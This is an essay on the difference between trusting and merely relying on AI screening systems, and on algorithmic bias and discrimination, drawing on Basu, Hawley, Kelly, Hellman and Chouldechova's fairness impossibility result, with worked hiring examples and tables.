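# Trust in an AI system's reliability and the expectation that it should not discriminate

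## Two senses of "expect", and what trust adds to reliance

The verb "expect" can describe two attitudes. A predictive expectation is a belief about what a person or system will do, and whoever holds it should revise it when the evidence contradicts it. A normative expectation is the view that a person or system ought to do something, and a breach does not by itself refute it. For example, a job applicant who knows that an employer's CV-screening system marks down women can predict a low mark and still hold that she ought to get the mark her record deserves. Receiving the low mark gives her no reason to abandon that normative expectation.

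The difference matters for AI because employers, lenders and public bodies use AI systems to sort people, and people who talk about trusting those systems often don't distinguish the two expectations. Someone who says she trusts a screening system may mean that it works dependably, that it treats applicants as it should, or both. Most of the philosophy and sociology that distinguishes these expectations is about how people deal with each other. It applies fairly well to an applicant's own attitudes toward an AI system, but philosophers disagree about whether such a system can betray anyone.

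### Telling the expectations apart

In *The Ethics of Expectations*, the philosopher Rima Basu compares two remarks. A lecturer can sensibly say "I expect students to do the reading, but I don't believe they will", and she may plan her class around the unread chapter. "I expect it will rain tomorrow, but I don't believe it will" is odd in the same way as G. E. Moore's example "It is raining, but I don't believe it", because the speaker takes back what she has just said. Expecting rain is predicting it, and nobody can coherently predict both that something will happen and that it won't. Expecting students to do the reading must be something else, or the admission of disbelief would cancel it too. The applicant can likewise say that she expects the system to treat her fairly but doesn't believe it will, though she can't say that she expects it to give her a low mark but doesn't believe it will.

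Predictions depend on evidence in a way that normative expectations do not. Expecting rain on a 5 percent chance is a mistake, but it is still proper to expect a friend at nine when his habitual lateness is strong evidence that he will be late. The difference is not one of tense, since predictions can, as Basu points out, concern the past, as when someone sees a wet driveway and expects that it rained last night.

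A second test, which Basu takes from an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's, is where the mistake lies when an expectation doesn't match the world. A shopper goes round a grocery store with a list of things to buy, while a detective follows and lists what goes into the cart. If both lists include milk but the cart has none, the shopper's mistake is in the shopping, while the detective's is in the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to come to match desires and intentions.

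The same distinction applies to a screening system. An analyst who forecasts the system's scores is in the detective's position, and if the scores come out differently, she revises her forecast. A rule that the system must score equally qualified women and men alike works like the shopper's list, so if the scores break the rule, the system should be corrected.

Basu acknowledges a gap in the comparison. A shopping list expresses what somebody wants, but students have no reason to care what their teacher happens to want, so her expectation that they do the reading must involve more than desire. Basu finds part of the answer in Cristina Bicchieri's proposal that expectations are beliefs, some about what will happen and some about what should, but thinks the weightier expectations people have of one another need further explanation. The applicant's case shows why the gap matters, and it is simpler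 than the case that interests Basu most, a parent's hopes for a child. The applicant wants the job, but nobody wrongs her if a better-qualified candidate gets it. Her expectation of fair treatment rests on a norm that binds whoever decides on applications, and it would stand even if she no longer wanted the job.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished two kinds of expectation by what people do after a disappointment. *A Purified Sociology of Law* (Rottleuthner, 1989) explains that people change cognitive expectations when events go against them, which Luhmann called learning. They keep normative expectations, and Luhmann defined normativity as "clinging to expectations despite disappointments". Keeping them takes some support, which societies provide through explanations for the deviant event (insanity, class bias, supernatural forces) and threats of sanctions. An applicant who attributes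 her low mark to skewed hiring records and then files a complaint is using both kinds of support. She may also be learning if she applies elsewhere the next month or leaves her first name off her CV.

Luhmann went on to build a theory of law from this material, in which law consists of normative expectations that people can generalise across time, subject matter and third parties. Rottleuthner thinks the theory fails because Luhmann also insists that minds and societies are separate kinds of system. The expectation in a person's head therefore cannot be the same thing as the "expectation" in a legal system, and the word "generalization" hides the move from one to the other. This objection does not affect Luhmann's remark about disappointment.

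As a test, though, the remark has a weakness, because people also cling to bad forecasts. A gambler who is sure after twenty losses that the next bet will win is refusing to learn, but no norm entitles him to a win. And an applicant worn down by rejections may stop demanding fairness, even though the norm still applies. Luhmann's criterion describes what people do with an expectation, but the sentences and the shopping lists are better guides to what they would be right to do.

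People usually have both expectations at once. "I expect you to be on your best behavior", another of Basu's examples, is partly a prediction and partly a prescription. An employer who buys screening software probably expects it to be fair in both senses. If an audit, which compares the software's outputs for different groups, then finds that it marks down women, the employer should drop the prediction but keep the demand. People can go wrong by continuing to believe that the software is fair because it ought to be, or by no longer asking for fairness because the bias is common knowledge.

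### From reliance to trust

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way. Garcia Martinez (2021), in *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, gives the examples of relying on bus timetables and chairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes the philosopher Richard Holton's view that a person who relies on something happening needs only to plan on it happening, and may still have doubts. So reliance involves a predictive expectation, but that expectation can be weak. An applicant who needs work may rely on a screening system she thinks poorly of, because it is the only route to a recruiter.

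Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 article from which much of the later debate starts, Annette Baier suggested a clue, which is that people who trust can be betrayed and not just disappointed, as they can be when they merely rely on someone. For example, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them.

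Baier explains trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may still have to buy there, and may count on new security guards to deter anyone from doing it again. Having stopped trusting their neighbours, they now rely on their neighbours' fear of the guards. On Baier's account, a person who trusts someone accepts that he could harm her, but is confident that he won't because he means her well.

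In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) also distinguishes trust from mere dependability. A man who has given his bank a standing order for flowers on the same date every year can be counted on for the birthday, but it would be ironic to speak of trusting him to remember it. To trust people is to leave them some discretion over how to look after one's interests, and a standing order leaves none. Baier mentions a well-programmed robot as an example of something that acts on cue without thereby being trustworthy.

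Holton challenged the appeal to goodwill with the example of a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's goodwill to get her to hand over money but doesn't trust her. On Holton's account, a person who trusts someone relies on him and is ready to feel betrayed if he fails her. This readiness belongs to what Holton, following P. F. Strawson, calls the participant stance, the attitude people take towards those they deal with as responsible persons. Some philosophers find this account incomplete because it doesn't say what would justify feeling betrayed. A customer might feel betrayed by a vending machine, but her feeling wouldn't show that she had grounds for it.

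*Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion 2024) retells an example of Katherine Hawley's in which a colleague called John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. After enough days, a co-worker may rely on them and be disappointed if he brings none one morning, but she isn't entitled to feel betrayed, because he never owed her lunch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* adds Hawley's variation, in which the two enjoy eating together regularly, he describes what he is planning for the next day, and she says how much she is looking forward to it. To the extent that he has taken on a commitment, she can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology if she goes hungry. John's record of bringing food could be the same in both versions. Kelp and Simion describe the difference as one between two kinds of expectation. Induction entitles the co-worker to predict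 the sandwiches, but only a norm that puts a duty on John could entitle her to expect them of him.

Hawley's definition follows from cases like this. For her, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they are committed to doing it and to rely on them to do it. Someone who holds the same belief but does not rely on the other person distrusts them. This explains why, in Garcia Martinez's examples, nobody distrusts a table for failing to tell the time or a friend for failing to buy champagne five days a week, since nobody believes that either is committed to doing so. Hawley's broad sense of "commitment" includes commitments that are implicit, that come with a role, or that the person who has them may not welcome.

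Hawley, however, limits when trust applies, and the limit bears on discrimination. She imagines two armed strangers who meet in a desert in the Wild West, where everyone knows that anything goes. Each has an obligation to let the other live, she says, but neither has a commitment to do so, so both trust and distrust are out of place. If she is right, a duty can exist where there was never a relationship of trust. An employer that has never promised anyone equal treatment can still owe it, and an applicant can expect it without first trusting the employer.

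Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, disagrees with Hawley about the strangers in the desert. One stranger could still trust the other not to shoot, however unwisely, if he believed that fellow travellers ought to spare each other. In Tallant's account, one person trusts another to do something when she believes that he ought to do it and that he would do it if called upon. Trust in this account combines a normative expectation with a predictive one.

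Tallant supports the predictive half with the case of Elizabeth, who has ordered food for a work dinner on which her promotion may depend. She learns, too late to make other plans, that the company is sincere and well-meaning but has a very poor delivery record. She still thinks it has a commitment to deliver on time, and she still relies on it. But she no longer believes the food will come, and it would be strange to say that she trusts the company to bring it. The case counts against Hawley's definition, under which she would still trust the company.

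The two accounts differ slightly on whether the applicant distrusts the employer who runs the screening system. If she thinks the employer has a commitment to treat her fairly but doesn't rely on the employer to meet it, Hawley would say she distrusts the employer. Tallant thinks distrust involves being unsure what someone will do, so if she is certain she will get the low mark, she merely lacks trust. On either account, she can lose her trust without changing her mind about what the employer ought to do.

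The link between trust and performance is also looser than the sandwich case suggests. Hinchman's *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* stipulates that trust is disappointed if and only if the trusted person does not do what they were trusted to do, then argues that disappointment and betrayal can each occur without the other. A woman who does what a friend trusted her to do, but only because somebody forced her, has betrayed the friend's trust without disappointing it. If unforeseen circumstances mean that keeping to the letter of a promise would harm the person it was for, a promisor who holds back for that reason disappoints the trust without betraying it.

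### The sexist employer

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, drawing on Nancy Nyquist Potter, describes a case much closer to the screening system. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears the legal penalties for doing otherwise. His behaviour is predictable, but many philosophers would deny that he is trustworthy. If the women know why he behaves as he does, he can disappoint them but hardly betray them, since they were counting only on his fear. Baier similarly says that if people discover someone keeps faith only because breaking it would harm them, they have good reason to stop trusting that person, though they may still rely on them.

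If treating the women well includes paying and promoting them on the same terms as men, the fearful employer does what the norm against discrimination requires of his conduct. He still lacks a decent motive. A normative expectation can concern conduct or motive, and people who expect equal treatment from an employer need not also hope for his goodwill. The applicant wants her CV scored without a penalty for her sex, and she could get that from a firm whose managers care only about avoiding lawsuits.

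The other version of the employer example is an argument against Russell Hardin, who explains trust by self-interest. On Hardin's account, a trustworthy person wants to keep a relationship going, which gives him a reason to "encapsulate" the other person's interests, or make them part of his own. Tallant quotes Hawley's illustration, in which someone who trusts a friend to look after a vase supposes that the friend has made its safety one of her own interests for the sake of the friendship. The employer who fears the courts does not meet this condition, because he has no wish to keep his relationships with the women and would fire them or avoid hiring them if he easily could.

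Suppose instead that the employer wants to keep the women around, and treats them reasonably well for that reason, but only so that he can daydream about having sex with them. The women have an interest in his not seeing them as sexual objects. Because they don't know about the daydreams, he can ignore that interest, look after enough of their other interests to keep them in their jobs, and count as trustworthy on Hardin's account. The women themselves would not call him trustworthy if they learned why they had been hired, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Hardin has described only reliability.

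Hardin has at least a partial answer, because he also holds that trust generally has three parts: the person who trusts, the person trusted, and what that person is trusted to do. The women might rightly trust this man to pay them properly, but they could not trust him to respect them. On this reading, the example counts against calling him trustworthy in general but leaves open whether he is trustworthy about pay.

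But motive also matters to the prediction. The fearful employer will behave well until the law changes or nobody enforces it, and the daydreamer until he loses interest. Someone who knows only their spotless records would predict the same future for both and miss the conditions under which each would stop behaving well. Even a person who doesn't care about betrayal could accept this reason for caring about motives.

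### The case for trust as prediction

Karen Jones calls theories that make trust a matter of prediction "risk-assessment views". On these views, people trust someone whenever they judge that the risk of relying on him is low, and a person is trustworthy if he is willing, for whatever reason, to do what others trust him to do. Defenders of these views do not try to distinguish trust from reliance. Their position has considerable merit, although critics treat the missing distinction as a plain defect and the employer examples make it look like one.

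In Baier's examples, people ask strangers for directions in foreign cities and fall asleep next to them on trains. They usually do so without any view about the strangers' goodwill. Jones observes, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that people are often content to trust while supposing only that the other person has psychological traits "sufficient to get the job done". Other explanations of such trust are possible, such as a presumption that most strangers are committed to common decency, but the risk-assessment view explains it with fewer assumptions.

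It also fits how people talk about machines. Kelp and Simion note that people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that hasn't passed a safety test in years. If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and cars cannot betray, then all these speakers are mistaken.

If trusting someone involves believing that he will do something, his record matters because it is evidence of whether he will, and trust differs from hope, which doesn't require that belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lending £100 to a loved one with a terrible history of repaying debts. The lender may be optimistic, but on a belief-based account she doesn't trust him, because she doesn't believe that he will pay. Similarly, Elizabeth's caterers need more than good intentions to feed her guests.

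The strongest consideration for someone in the applicant's position is that, in practice, an employer who fears a lawsuit and checks the software every month may protect her better than a well-meaning one who never checks it. A risk assessor can also take fairness into account. She can predict whether the system will give equal scores to equally qualified women and men, gather evidence about it, and rely on the system only if the evidence is good. Anyone who thinks reliability is enough should probably mean reliability of this kind, which is a much better position than indifference to discrimination.

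Some cases still do not fit the predictive view. Parents may lend a teenager the family car while believing that he could well misuse it, hoping that he will grow into the responsibility. Jones and others hold that in such "therapeutic trust" the parents think he ought to take care of the car but are not optimistic that he will. Some people also go on trusting a friend despite evidence of guilt. A defender of the predictive view can reply, not absurdly, that the parents are only acting as if they trusted the teenager and that the loyal friend is being irrational.

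John's sandwiches are a harder case for a theory that relies only on predictions. The prediction fails in the same way whether or not he has a commitment, so the theory cannot explain why he owes an apology only when he has one. The same limit applies to the risk assessor who predicts equal scores. Her evidence can show whether the system produces equal scores, but not that unequal scores would wrong anybody. She must already have thought they would, or she would have had no particular reason to test for them.

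Part of this disagreement is verbal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is relying on someone and believing that they will come through, and its failure warrants disappointment. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other person ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason, and this is the kind of trust that can be betrayed. Someone who accepts this distinction can agree with everything the risk assessor says about predictive trust while denying that she can infer what a system ought to do from what it will do.

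### Four cases for the screening system

Reliability is how dependably a system does a stated task under stated conditions, so whether a system counts as reliable depends on how the task is described. If the task is to apply one scoring rule consistently, a system that takes ten points off every woman's CV can be perfectly reliable. If the task is to score applicants on their qualifications alone, the same system fails every time. Both descriptions are legitimate, but including fairness in the task hides the fact that an applicant can predict an unfair result as confidently as a fair one. With the narrower task, reliability and fairness can vary separately.

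Suppose two CVs differ only in the applicant's sex, and the employer runs each through the system many times. "Fair" here means only that the woman's CV does not get lower marks because of her sex, which is one part of what people mean by the absence of discrimination. The erratic but fair system corresponds to Elizabeth's caterers, because its makers aimed at equal treatment but their competence is in doubt.

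| Case | Marks out of 100 for the matching CVs | What the woman can predict | What she can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable and fair | 74 for both, on every run | Her mark, and that a man would get the same | Equal treatment, which she already has |
| Reliably unfair | 74 for the man and 64 for the woman, on every run | Her mark, including the ten points she will lose | Equal treatment, however well she foresaw the breach |
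| Fair in aim but erratic | Anything from 55 to 90 for either, with no lean towards one sex | Very little about her own mark, though women as a group should do no worse than men | A competent assessment; she has no complaint of unequal treatment by sex |
| Neither | Wide swings for both, with the woman's marks ten points lower on average | Very little about her own mark, though women as a group should do worse | Equal treatment and a competent assessment, even if a lucky run gives her a high mark |

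## What makes an output biased or discriminatory

Whether a mark is biased depends on what it is compared with. The reliably unfair system takes ten points off a woman's CV, and most people would call it biased, but a statistician might not. Suppose the mark forecasts the rating a manager will give the new employee after a year, and the firm's managers rate women ten points below men who do the job equally well. A mark of 64 is then exactly right as a forecast of the rating, but ten points too low as a measure of the work the woman would do.

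Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an older, neutral sense, for any deviation from a standard. An estimate has a statistical bias if it deviates from a statistical standard, such as the true value in a population, and a judgement has a moral bias if it deviates from a moral norm. The same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. When they wrote, women made up 7.8 percent of American aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population, so both show a statistical bias by that standard. Neither shows a moral bias by itself, because that depends on why the imbalance exists and how jobs ought to be distributed. But Danks and London think the engineering figure gives better grounds for suspicion, since these professions have a history of discrimination against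 women and not against men.

Anyone who calls a system biased, even in a purely statistical sense, needs to state the standard they are using. A self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh's streets may fit the driving there perfectly and still be biased as a car for the whole United States.

The car is an example of bias in training data, one of five sources that Danks and London list. Bias of "algorithmic focus" comes from choosing which information to use. If the law forbids a variable that helps prediction, a developer must depart from either the legal standard by using it or the statistical standard by leaving it out. Processing bias comes from the algorithm's method, and developers often introduce it on purpose, for example to stop a model from fitting the noise in a small sample.

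Bias can also arise after developers finish a system. In transfer context bias, someone uses the system outside its intended setting, such as when a rural clinic allocates care using software built for a research hospital's resources. In interpretation bias, someone misreads the output. A recruiter who treated the forecast of managers' ratings as a measure of ability would be making this mistake, and new training data would not correct it.

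### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly also defines bias as a departure from a standard, but adds that the departure must be systematic. A basketball referee who makes random mistakes is incompetent, while one who keeps favouring the same team is biased. By this test, the erratic system in the table above is not biased, however bad its marks are, because its errors don't favour either sex.

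Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "biased" from an innocuous one. A biased referee departs from a genuine norm, impartiality, and deserves criticism, whereas a biased coin departs only from the standard that fair coins set. Antony (2022) points out that nothing is wrong with a coin that is more likely to land on one face.

Some systematic errors don't look like biases in either sense. Kelly mentions people who always mispronounce a certain word or always make the same mistake in long division. The review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of a referee who misapplies one foul rule in the same way every time, equally often against both teams. Under Kelly's definition, he is biased because he departs systematically from the rules of basketball, but intuitively he just doesn't know the rule. Kelly defends his definition by saying that he is sharpening a loose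 concept, not trying to match every ordinary use of the word.

A screening system that marked everybody ten points too low would be like that referee. A statistician would call it biased, but women would have no more reason to complain than men. The part of Kelly's account relevant to discrimination is symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike. The review recalls a remark by the American football player Forrest Gregg that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated all the players the same, like dogs. Such treatment can be symmetrical and still be bad, because symmetry is only one norm among several.

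Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, argues instead that bias is whatever leads a mind or machine to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. People see bumps and hollows in a flat picture, for example, because their visual system treats light as coming from above. A learning algorithm likewise needs some "inductive bias" to generalize beyond its training examples. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), denies that inconclusive evidence explains many of the standard cases, while Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has an innocuous sense at all. This dispute matters little to the applicant, who has to say which norm the system breaches whichever usage is correct.

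### A harmless bias and an objectionable forecast

Some statistical biases make estimates more accurate. Suppose that applicants' real skill averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and that an employer measures it with a test whose random error also has a standard deviation of 10. The raw result has no statistical bias, since its errors would cancel out over many sittings, but its average squared error is 100. The employer can reduce this by moving every result halfway towards 70, so that an 80 becomes a 75. The adjusted result is biased because it puts strong applicants too low and weak ones too high, which adds 25 to the average squared error. But the adjustment also halves the random error, which cuts its contribution from 100 to 25, so the total is 50.

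Danks and London mean this kind of trade-off when they say that a developer may have good reason to choose a biased estimator. The trade-off is also morally harmless in this example, because the employer uses the same formula for everyone, so the applicants stay in the same order and nobody loses a place.

Now suppose that women's skill averages 66 and men's 74, because earlier employers gave most of the training to men, and that the spread within each sex is still 10. Moving every test result halfway towards 70 gives an average squared error of 54. If the employer instead moves women's results halfway towards 66 and men's halfway towards 74, the error falls to 50. If skill and test errors are normally distributed, no other use of the test result and the applicant's sex gives a better forecast, and the forecasts are right on average for both sexes. But when a woman and a man both score 80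 on the test, the employer now forecasts 73 for her and 77 for him, because other women did not receive the training that men did.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Those four points are a case of direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex or race. US law calls it disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Its US counterpart is disparate impact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of an employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches. The rule does not mention sex, but more women than men lose their jobs because of it. A fire department might have an adequate justification for the rule if firefighters had to be that tall.

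Direct discrimination does not require hostility. An employer who fires a woman because he thinks women of her age are likely to be absent after a pregnancy may care only about staffing, but he is still discriminating by sex, even if he is right about the group average. Nor can we reliably tell from someone's intention whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. A misogynist who chooses a height rule because it excludes women is discriminating indirectly. An evaluator with an unconscious bias can discriminate directly and sincerely deny it.

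### Why deleting the trait is not enough

Deleting sex from the data often fails to remove the bias, because other information in the data correlates with sex. Suppose that equal numbers of women and men apply, that 80 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men have a gap in their employment history, and that a gap makes no difference to skill within either sex. Even without the sex column, applicants with a gap average 66.9 and applicants without one average 72.5, because eight out of nine people with a gap are women. A model built on this data will therefore give lower scores to applicants with a gap. Most women will lose points as before, and so will the few men who have gaps.

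The gap is a proxy for sex, meaning that it carries information about sex because the two are correlated. Deleting it as well would still leave part-time work, hobbies and the name of a college. Each may be a weak clue to sex, but a model can combine dozens of them.

Some proxies are also what an evaluator wants to know about. Johnson imagines Dr. R, a reasonable and reliable evaluator who avoids all information about gender and judges applicants to a mathematics programme by their standardised test scores alone. Johnson argues that if women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, Dr. R's method could still be a form of gender bias. Dr. R could not remove this bias by hiding more information unless that included the scores.

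Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to classify a proxy that picks out all the women and none of the men. In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen propose a third category, "non-direct" discrimination, for such cases. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts and Binns (2024) consider when EU law might treat algorithmic decisions as direct discrimination.

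Danks and London describe the reverse case, in which sex is the proxy. Suppose sex correlates with a job-relevant trait that nobody would object to using but that is hard to measure. They leave open whether an employer may use sex in its place. Answering that question requires a view about why discrimination is wrong.

### What is wrong with discriminating

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that direct discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. An act demeans someone if it expresses disrespect for her standing as a moral equal and comes from someone with power over her. What an act expresses depends on history. Firing people for the number of syllables in their surnames demeans nobody, because that trait has no history of being used to treat people as inferior. Employers have long used sex that way, so on this account docking women four points can be demeaning even when the averages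 behind the deduction are correct. Benjamin Eidelson doubts that social meaning matters apart from harm or bad attitudes, since a tourist who innocently utters a foreign slur and hurts nobody does not obviously do wrong.

Other philosophers, including Eidelson, locate the disrespect in the discriminator's thinking. Larry Alexander first suggested that the wrong lies in acting on a false belief that someone has a lower moral status. An employer who believes only that women have had less training has no such belief, so using the group average would be acceptable by that standard. Eidelson sets a stricter standard, under which an employer shows disrespect by failing to give a woman's interests the same weight as other people's. He could probably accept the use of averages by an employer who had considered how the four-point adjustment would hurt women and found no alternative. He would object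 more to an employer who never asked whether a longer test, with less random error, would make the adjustment unnecessary.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Richard Arneson hold that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and that this harm counts for more when it falls on people who are already badly off. They would judge the four points by their consequences. More accurate hiring has some benefits, but if the lost points keep women out of the jobs that provide training, women's average will stay at 66 and next year's forecast will be just as accurate. The main difficulty for this account is a case in which a man fires a woman out of secret sexism, but she immediately finds a better job and never learns his motive, and no other woman is affected. Many people think he still wrongs her. A defender of the harm account can answer that his character is bad but his act was permissible,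 though this answer seems too lenient.

Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as the equals of others. It can do this by keeping a social group in a lower position, or by denying someone a good she needs to participate fully in society. It can also take away what Moreau calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to make decisions about one's life without always having to count one's sex or race as a drawback. This is close to the common complaint that people deserve to be treated as individuals. The woman who scored 80 has other women's average result counted against her, whatever she has done herself. On Moreau's account, it can therefore be wrong to act on an accurate generalisation, although the right to deliberative freedom gives way when it would harm other people's interests too much.

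The complaint about individuals goes too far if it rules out every inference from groups. Hinsch argues in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that judging people by statistics about others who share their features is a universal strategy of rational expectation and is not generally impermissible. One of his examples is that women who have faced discrimination from employers can reasonably expect more of it. The applicant's prediction of a low mark may well be an inference of this kind. However, the employer's prediction may keep her from getting a job, whereas hers does no such harm to employers. This difference suggests that only some uses of group averages are objectionable.

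No single account seems to cover everything. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, concludes that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain some standard cases of direct discrimination but explain indirect and algorithmic discrimination less well. Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, suggest that bias in Kelly's sense is common to all wrongful discrimination. This unifies the cases but leaves open which norm a given decision breaches. Under all of these accounts, the accuracy of a group average is not enough to determine whether an employer may use it.

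### Would better data cure it?

Someone who thinks reliability is enough can reply that most of what people call bias is error that better data would remove, and for many systems this is right. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) discusses face recognition software that identifies white faces better than Black ones, which critics attribute to the small number of Black people in the training photographs. If they are right, adding photographs of Black people should reduce both the errors and the difference between the groups. The moral and engineering complaints then have the same remedy, although people may still disagree about which errors to equalise.

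The managers who underrate women also produce inaccurate data, but more reviews from them would only let a model copy their bias more precisely. The employer would first have to suspect the reviews, then measure the work in some other way. Arrest records raise the same problem, as Hellman notes, because they reflect where the police look as well as who commits crimes.

The reply fails when the data accurately record the results of injustice. Hellman's example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse, who is more likely to die in the coming year than a similar woman who has not been abused. Her risk remains high even if she leaves her abuser. A life insurer that sets prices by risk will correctly predict this and charge her more. Better data would not help her, because knowing more about the abuse would let the insurer charge her for it more exactly. In Hellman's terms, the insurer compounds the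 injustice by using the abuse as a reason to charge her more, which adds a financial harm to the physical one.

Hellman extends the argument to the case of Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because the state underfunded her school. An employer who rejects her is responding to her lack of skills, not to the injustice itself. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility because it chose its hiring criteria knowing that some applicants had attended underfunded schools, though it bears less than the state. Changing the criteria may not solve the problem. In another of her examples, a lender stops using income, which reflects racial discrimination in hiring, and instead uses credit history, health and marital status, which may reflect it too.

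Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, and that other reasons can outweigh it. A hospital should still reject an unqualified surgeon, even if she is unqualified because her school was bad. A critic could go further and argue that only the state wronged Aliyah, and that the employer judged her skills correctly. This is a serious objection to Hellman's view of the employer, but it is less convincing about Amy's insurer, which acts on the abuse itself. More accurate data would not settle this dispute, because it is about who owes what to whom.

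The defender of reliability could make fairness part of the insurer's task, as with the CV scores, and call an insurer that overcharged Amy unreliable at setting fair prices. This requires a standard of fairness, which no amount of data about deaths can provide. Danks and London describe developers who deliberately train a healthcare system on data that reflect the distribution they want instead of the one they find. The developers must first decide which distribution is right.

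Narayanan (2026) argues in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear connection with what happens to people. Much depends on how an organisation uses the output. Amy's complaint is about the insurer's price. If the police used the insurer's forecast to decide who most urgently needs protection, she would want it to be as accurate as possible.

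## How an accurate system can still treat groups unequally

There are several ways to measure the accuracy Amy would want from a police forecast, and a system can do equally well for all groups on one measure while doing much worse for some groups on another.

A claim that a system is reliable is incomplete unless it gives the task, the population, the conditions of use and the error rate. Hospitals lacked some of this information about the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians could not easily have noticed these error rates, because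 they see alerts for one patient at a time.

Accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of all cases classified correctly, would have been a poor guide here. The published figures imply that about 7 percent of the hospitalisations involved sepsis and that the model classified about 80 percent of all hospitalisations correctly. A device that never gave an alert would have classified about 93 percent correctly.

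A system's reliability also depends on the population being assessed. The developers of SCORE2, which estimates Europeans' ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, adjusted it to the average risk in each of four regions. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports Dutch analyses in which SCORE2 performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. It can therefore be reliable for a region as a whole without being reliable for the poorer people who live there.

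### The same scores for two groups

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs. Screening software gives each a high or low score, and the employer accepts all the high scorers and rejects everyone else. In both groups, 80 percent of the high scorers and 20 percent of the low scorers are qualified. The only difference is that A has 50 high scorers and B has 20.

| | Group A | Group B |
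|---|---|---|
| High score, qualified | 40 | 16 |
| High score, unqualified | 10 | 4 |
| Low score, qualified | 10 | 16 |
| Low score, unqualified | 40 | 64 |
| Qualified in total | 50 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Qualified among high scorers | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Rejected among the qualified | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Accepted among the unqualified | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

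A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high scorers who are qualified. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people who get a low score, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people who get a high score.

Scores are calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the outcome occurs, so that 80 percent of cases given a probability of 80 percent turn out positive. If "high" stands for a probability of 80 percent and "low" for 20 percent, the software's scores are calibrated within each group. An employer can trust a high score equally whichever group the applicant comes from.

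A qualified applicant instead wants to know how likely she is to be rejected. The chance is 20 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. Both the employer and the applicant have counted correctly, but the employer counts how many people with the same score are qualified, while the applicant looks at what scores qualified people get.

A third comparison, statistical parity, ignores qualifications and requires the same acceptance rate in both groups. Here the rates are 50 and 20 percent, a gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule of thumb in US employment practice. A perfectly accurate system would also fail statistical parity, since it would accept 50 people from A and 32 from B.

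### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Even with better software, the employer usually can't get both the same PPV and the same error rates for the two groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used a simple equation to show why.

Let p be a group's base rate and n its size. The group has pn qualified members, and (1 − FNR) × pn of them get high scores. For every qualified high scorer there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones, so a PPV of 80 percent means one unqualified high scorer for every four qualified. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by (1 − p)n, the number of unqualified people, gives the false positive rate:

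FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. For group B it is 0.32/0.68 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.06. Both results match the table.

If the groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, everything on the right is equal except p/(1 − p). So if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. For example, the employer could reject 37.5 percent of A's high scorers at random. Half of the qualified people in A would then be rejected, as in B, and the PPV would still be 80 percent in both groups. But the FPR would be 12.5 percent in A and 6 percent in B, and nobody in B would benefit. The employer could instead accept 60 percent of B's low scorers at random. This would lower B's FNR to 20 percent, but only 38 percent of the people accepted from B would be qualified.

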